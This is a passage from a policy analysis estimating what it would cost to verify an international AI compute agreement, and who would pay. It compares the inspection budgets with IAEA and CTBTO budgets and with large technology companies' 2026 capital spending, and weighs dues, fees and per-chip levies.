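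Baker recommends building an incomplete system first, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly if governments became more worried. The strongest nuclear regimes all grew out of weaker ones. Running the low case while spending $100 million a year on development would cost about $440 million a year. The risk is that chips would keep spreading in the meantime, so tightening the system later would have to start with a much larger search.

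In the cost model, it is cheaper to assume determined cheating when designing equipment than when staffing sites. Designing equipment to withstand a determined government adds at most a few hundred million dollars a year, even if development costs $1 billion, while staffing every site as if its owner were cheating adds billions. Daley proposes that both sides agree in advance on which methods of cheating to test, then publish the results with ranges of uncertainty. Only methods that worked in those tests would justify more inspectors.

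### Which inputs are data and which are guesses

The number of chips is the best-supported input, although Epoch AI's ranges often span a factor of two. The pay figures come from official American data and IFP's budget for CAISI. The number of large sites is inferred from estimates of electricity use, and two rough methods give similar results. The estimate for small clusters is much weaker because it relies on a pattern taken from a ranking of a different kind of machine.

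Other inputs are based on analogies. The size of headquarters comes from the CTBTO, and the range of 0.7 to 3.9 inspection staff per site comes from the IAEA's experience with inspectors' travel and office work. Panda and McKeon caution that AI researchers often mix two kinds of verification. The IAEA looks for diversion within a country's civilian nuclear program, whereas arms-control treaties let states check each other under rules written for each treaty. Those checks can be extremely intrusive or entirely remote. The model also mixes the two, taking its quarterly visits from the IAEA and its permanent presence from arms-control treaties, and a US–Chinese agreement might not resemble either.

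The three inputs that most affect the total are guesses: how long inspectors need at a data center, what share of chips needs a device, and how much the device slows those chips. Petrie and Aarne's percentages for the price of a device are targets, and nobody has measured the slowdown in a working data center. Inspection time would be the easiest of the three to measure. Ten trial inspections at data centers whose owners volunteered would cost about $660,000 at the IAEA's average cost per inspection, and could take place before any government agreed to a limit.

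## The total compared with AI capital spending

The middle case in the cost model, $1.6 billion a year, is more than three times the IAEA's budget but small next to what companies pay for the chips and buildings that inspectors would check. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after they reported results in late October.

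| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

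Companies often revise their spending plans by more than verification would cost. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, three times the middle-case cost of verification, because data-center capacity it had arranged to rent arrived late (Martin 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Figures for past spending also differ by more than the middle case. Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion for Amazon's third quarter, whereas the Financial Times, as relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, gives $75.8 billion. The higher figure probably includes leases that the lower one excludes.

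### What the total includes and omits

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud unit, which builds the data centers, accounted for about 65 percent of its third-quarter capital spending (own calculation). Meta (2026) attributes this year's increase to both its AI laboratories and its core business. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its latest quarterly total on short-lived equipment (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*), but that includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips.

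The total also omits a lot of AI spending, most importantly by Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so it is little help in estimating what China could afford. It leaves out Oracle, one of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, and SpaceX, which plans to spend $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

Neither problem changes the comparison much. The middle-case cost is 0.22 percent of $730 billion, the midpoint of the spending plans. If a third of that money had nothing to do with AI, the share would be 0.33 percent. Adding SpaceX's spending instead would make it 0.20 percent (own arithmetic).

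The next table makes the same comparison for the other cases and for the existing inspectorates. The shares and times are own arithmetic.

| Budget | Yearly amount | Share of $730 billion | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | $148 million | 0.02% | 1.8 hours |
| IAEA verification, regular budget | $197 million | 0.03% | 2.4 hours |
| Low case | $350 million | 0.05% | 4 hours |
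| IAEA, whole regular budget | $508 million | 0.07% | 6 hours |
| Middle case | $1.6 billion | 0.22% | 19 hours |
| High case | $15.2 billion | 2.1% | 7.6 days |

A target of 0.1 percent would raise $725 million from capital spending of $725 billion, which is near the low end of the companies' plans. That would cover the low case twice over but less than half of the middle case. The high case would be a serious expense, since 2 percent is about the most added cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would ordinarily tolerate.

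### Judging the cost in proportion

These shares matter only if governments judge the cost of verification relative to something else. Baker assumes they do, and argues that his ratio of inspection work to world output would hold even if production grew beyond the 2.5 billion chips he imagines. If the stock doubled, inspectors would have to examine twice as many chips, but the world would also have to be twice as rich to buy them, provided that research kept its share of world output and used most of the chips. Baker also allows for chip spending rising to 20 percent of output without economic growth, which would raise the ratio by at most a factor of eight.

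The argument does not fit current conditions well, because the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 while world output grew by a few percent. Capital spending is a better yardstick because it pays for the chips. The four companies' capital spending was 84 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down. If the stock of chips tripled again, the middle case would cost $2.4 billion, or 0.24 percent of $1 trillion. That is almost the same share as now, so Baker's conclusion may still hold if cost is measured against capital spending. The high case would rise from 2.1 to 2.5 percent of capital spending, because every new chip would need a device (own arithmetic).

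Verification costs would be a larger share of AI capital spending if the agreement reduced that spending. A limit that halved the four companies' purchases would double the share in the middle case to 0.44 percent (own arithmetic), and inspectors would still have to monitor every chip bought in earlier years.

### Companies have the money, but governments pay

Governments fund inspectorates and companies buy the chips, so a finance ministry deciding whether to contribute $300 million to a new agency will compare that sum with other government programs, not with Amazon's construction budget.

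Governments can tax the companies or charge them fees, and the companies might bear part of the cost anyway. In the middle case, the monitoring devices and the slowdown they cause would cost $300 million a year, which the agreement could leave to the chips' owners.

However, the companies have less spare cash than their spending suggests. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62.4 billion over the last twelve months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Verification would cost 2.6 percent of that in the middle case and 24 percent in the high case (own arithmetic). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Meta Aktienanalyse* (2026). Shareholders already worried about AI spending would probably notice a 2 percent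 surcharge but would hardly notice one of 0.2 percent.

Dividing the cost is even more awkward between the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. If they split the middle case equally, at $800 million each, and Chinese companies spend a tenth as much as the four American ones, China's share would be about 1.1 percent of its companies' spending and the American share 0.11 percent (own arithmetic, with an assumed figure for China). China could reasonably ask for a smaller share.

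### Small sums that governments still dispute

The record of existing inspectorates is the best evidence against judging verification costs in proportion to AI capital spending. IAEA members refused a 3.8 percent budget increase, which would be about $19 million on a budget of the present size. The four companies spend that much in 14 minutes (own arithmetic). No large member that refused the increase did so because it could not afford its share.

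Baker's own history of nuclear negotiations has similar cases. Developing countries repeatedly worried that new IAEA safeguards would take money from technical assistance, which they valued more. The chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, recalled that the armed forces complained about the costs of eliminating weapons and about inspections interrupting their operations. Her team simplified the inspections as a result. The US military could easily have paid for more, so the people who bear the costs probably don't think of them as shares of world output.

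But governments do pay when they consider a subject important. The Trump administration, for example, requested $450 million for its export-control bureau. Baker thought in 2023 that states would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI was a low security priority. He expected that to change if the risks became more pressing, and the American and Chinese presidents have since discussed AI at a summit. Fees would also give an inspectorate a separate source of income, protecting it from the yearly argument over dues.

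### Costs that money does not cover

Leaks and delays could matter more than any of these budgets. If a leak during inspections cost the four companies the equivalent of 1 percent of one year's capital spending, they would lose $7.3 billion, more than four times the middle case (own arithmetic). Nobody knows how likely such a leak is. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, no one had substantiated any unauthorized disclosure of safeguards information since 1970, despite states' fears of industrial espionage. That record is reassuring about the inspectorate's discipline, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because someone can copy a finished model in one theft, whereas the design of a nuclear plant is useful only to a state that can build one.

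Delays in approving equipment would add to the cost. Alphabet says that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure last quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the same share applied to all $730 billion, the companies would buy about $475 billion of such equipment this year. Leaving it idle for one extra week while inspectors approved it would waste about $1.5 billion (own arithmetic), nearly as much as the whole middle case. An inspectorate could therefore justify doubling its staff if that saved a week.

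The more serious kind of delay is the time between a violation and its discovery. In nuclear verification, breakout time is how long a state needs to build a weapon once it has decided to. The Iran deal aimed to keep it at around a year. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, considers it plausible, though not certain, that the equivalent for AI could be hours or less for some important changes. He thinks inspectors could track the ten largest data centers but would find the largest 100 or 1,000 much harder. He also points out that few people doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, and the country was bombed anyway. More money for verification would not have helped in that case.

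Much of this objection concerns rules on what AI systems do, such as whether a company has switched off a safety feature. The objection is weaker against a limit on training compute, since a run at the upper thresholds takes months even on hundreds of thousands of chips. More spending can also make inspection faster. Keeping inspectors at all 1,000 sites around the clock would add $3.8 billion a year, or about 0.5 percent of the four companies' spending (own arithmetic). That would be a poor investment if governments then took six months to respond to the inspectors' findings. Brundage himself favours an inspectorate and thinks AI auditors might eventually help with the fastest changes.

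### Dues, fees and paid auditors

The IAEA and the CTBTO base their dues on the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on national income. For 2025 to 2027 it assigns 22 percent to the United States and about 20 percent to China. Under that scale, the middle case would cost the United States about $350 million a year and China about $320 million, and other countries would pay more than half of the total (own arithmetic). Most of those countries have few AI chips, so although they might still benefit from the agreement, they would have a good argument for paying less.

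Dues could instead depend on where the chips are. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by making states that possess chemical weapons pay for verifying that the weapons are destroyed. MIRI's draft treaty comes close to this by at first charging only the United States and China.

Companies could also pay directly. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. A similar fee for AI would have to apply equally in all member states, because Congress would probably abolish it if American operators paid and Chinese ones did not. In the negotiations over nuclear safeguards, countries without nuclear weapons similarly feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, as Baker recounts.

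Under a third arrangement, companies hire the inspectors, as in Avellar's proposal for accredited private auditors. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to overlook problems, so the companies should pay into a common fund, and the inspectorate should assign the auditors and pay them from it. Even then, neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on auditors who answer to the other's government. Avellar also suggests that export checks could serve as a trial for the checks in future AI agreements. In that case, export-control budgets might cover part of the cost of developing them.

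### A fee per chip

A yearly fee on every AI chip in use is simple to calculate:

fee per chip = amount to be raised / number of chips that pay

In the middle case, owners would pay for their own monitoring devices and slowdowns, which leaves about $1.3 billion a year to be covered by a fee. Spread over 20 million H100-equivalents, the fee would be $65 a year for each, or about 0.26 percent of the $25,000 price of an H100, and $325 over five years. A university with 16 H100s would pay $1,040 a year if the rule covered it, and a company with 100,000 would pay $6.5 million (own arithmetic). The fee should be based on computing power, because charging per physical chip would make companies with many weak chips pay too much.

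A $65 fee is too small to give someone who paid $25,000 for a chip much reason to hide it. A larger problem is that inspection costs do not rise in proportion to the number of chips. The owner of a site with 10,000 chips would pay $650,000, but checking the site would cost $931,000 a year. For a site with a million chips, the fee would be $65 million, although checking it might take only a few more inspectors. Charging a fixed amount per site and a smaller amount per chip would be fairer, and would encourage companies to use fewer, larger sites, which are cheaper to inspect.

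Governments could also charge once, when a chip is sold. The stock grew by roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so a fee of $100 per H100-equivalent would raise the same $1.3 billion. Amazon says it installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to D'Innocenzio. That is about 2.25 million a year, for which Amazon would owe up to $225 million, or 0.1 percent of its planned capital spending (own arithmetic). It would owe less if many of its chips were weaker than an H100.

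A levy on manufacturers would be the easiest to collect because there are so few of them. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to *Meta Aktienanalyse*. If sales continued at that rate, 0.28 percent of them would cover the $1.3 billion (own arithmetic). But the levy would miss Chinese chips and those that Amazon and Alphabet design for themselves unless it applied to every maker.

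Both charges on sales would raise less money if the agreement reduced chip purchases. If it cut purchases by four-fifths, the one-off fee would have to rise to $500 per chip to raise the same amount, just when the inspectorate was busiest. A yearly fee avoids this problem because owners of the 20 million chips already in use could go on paying $65 a year.
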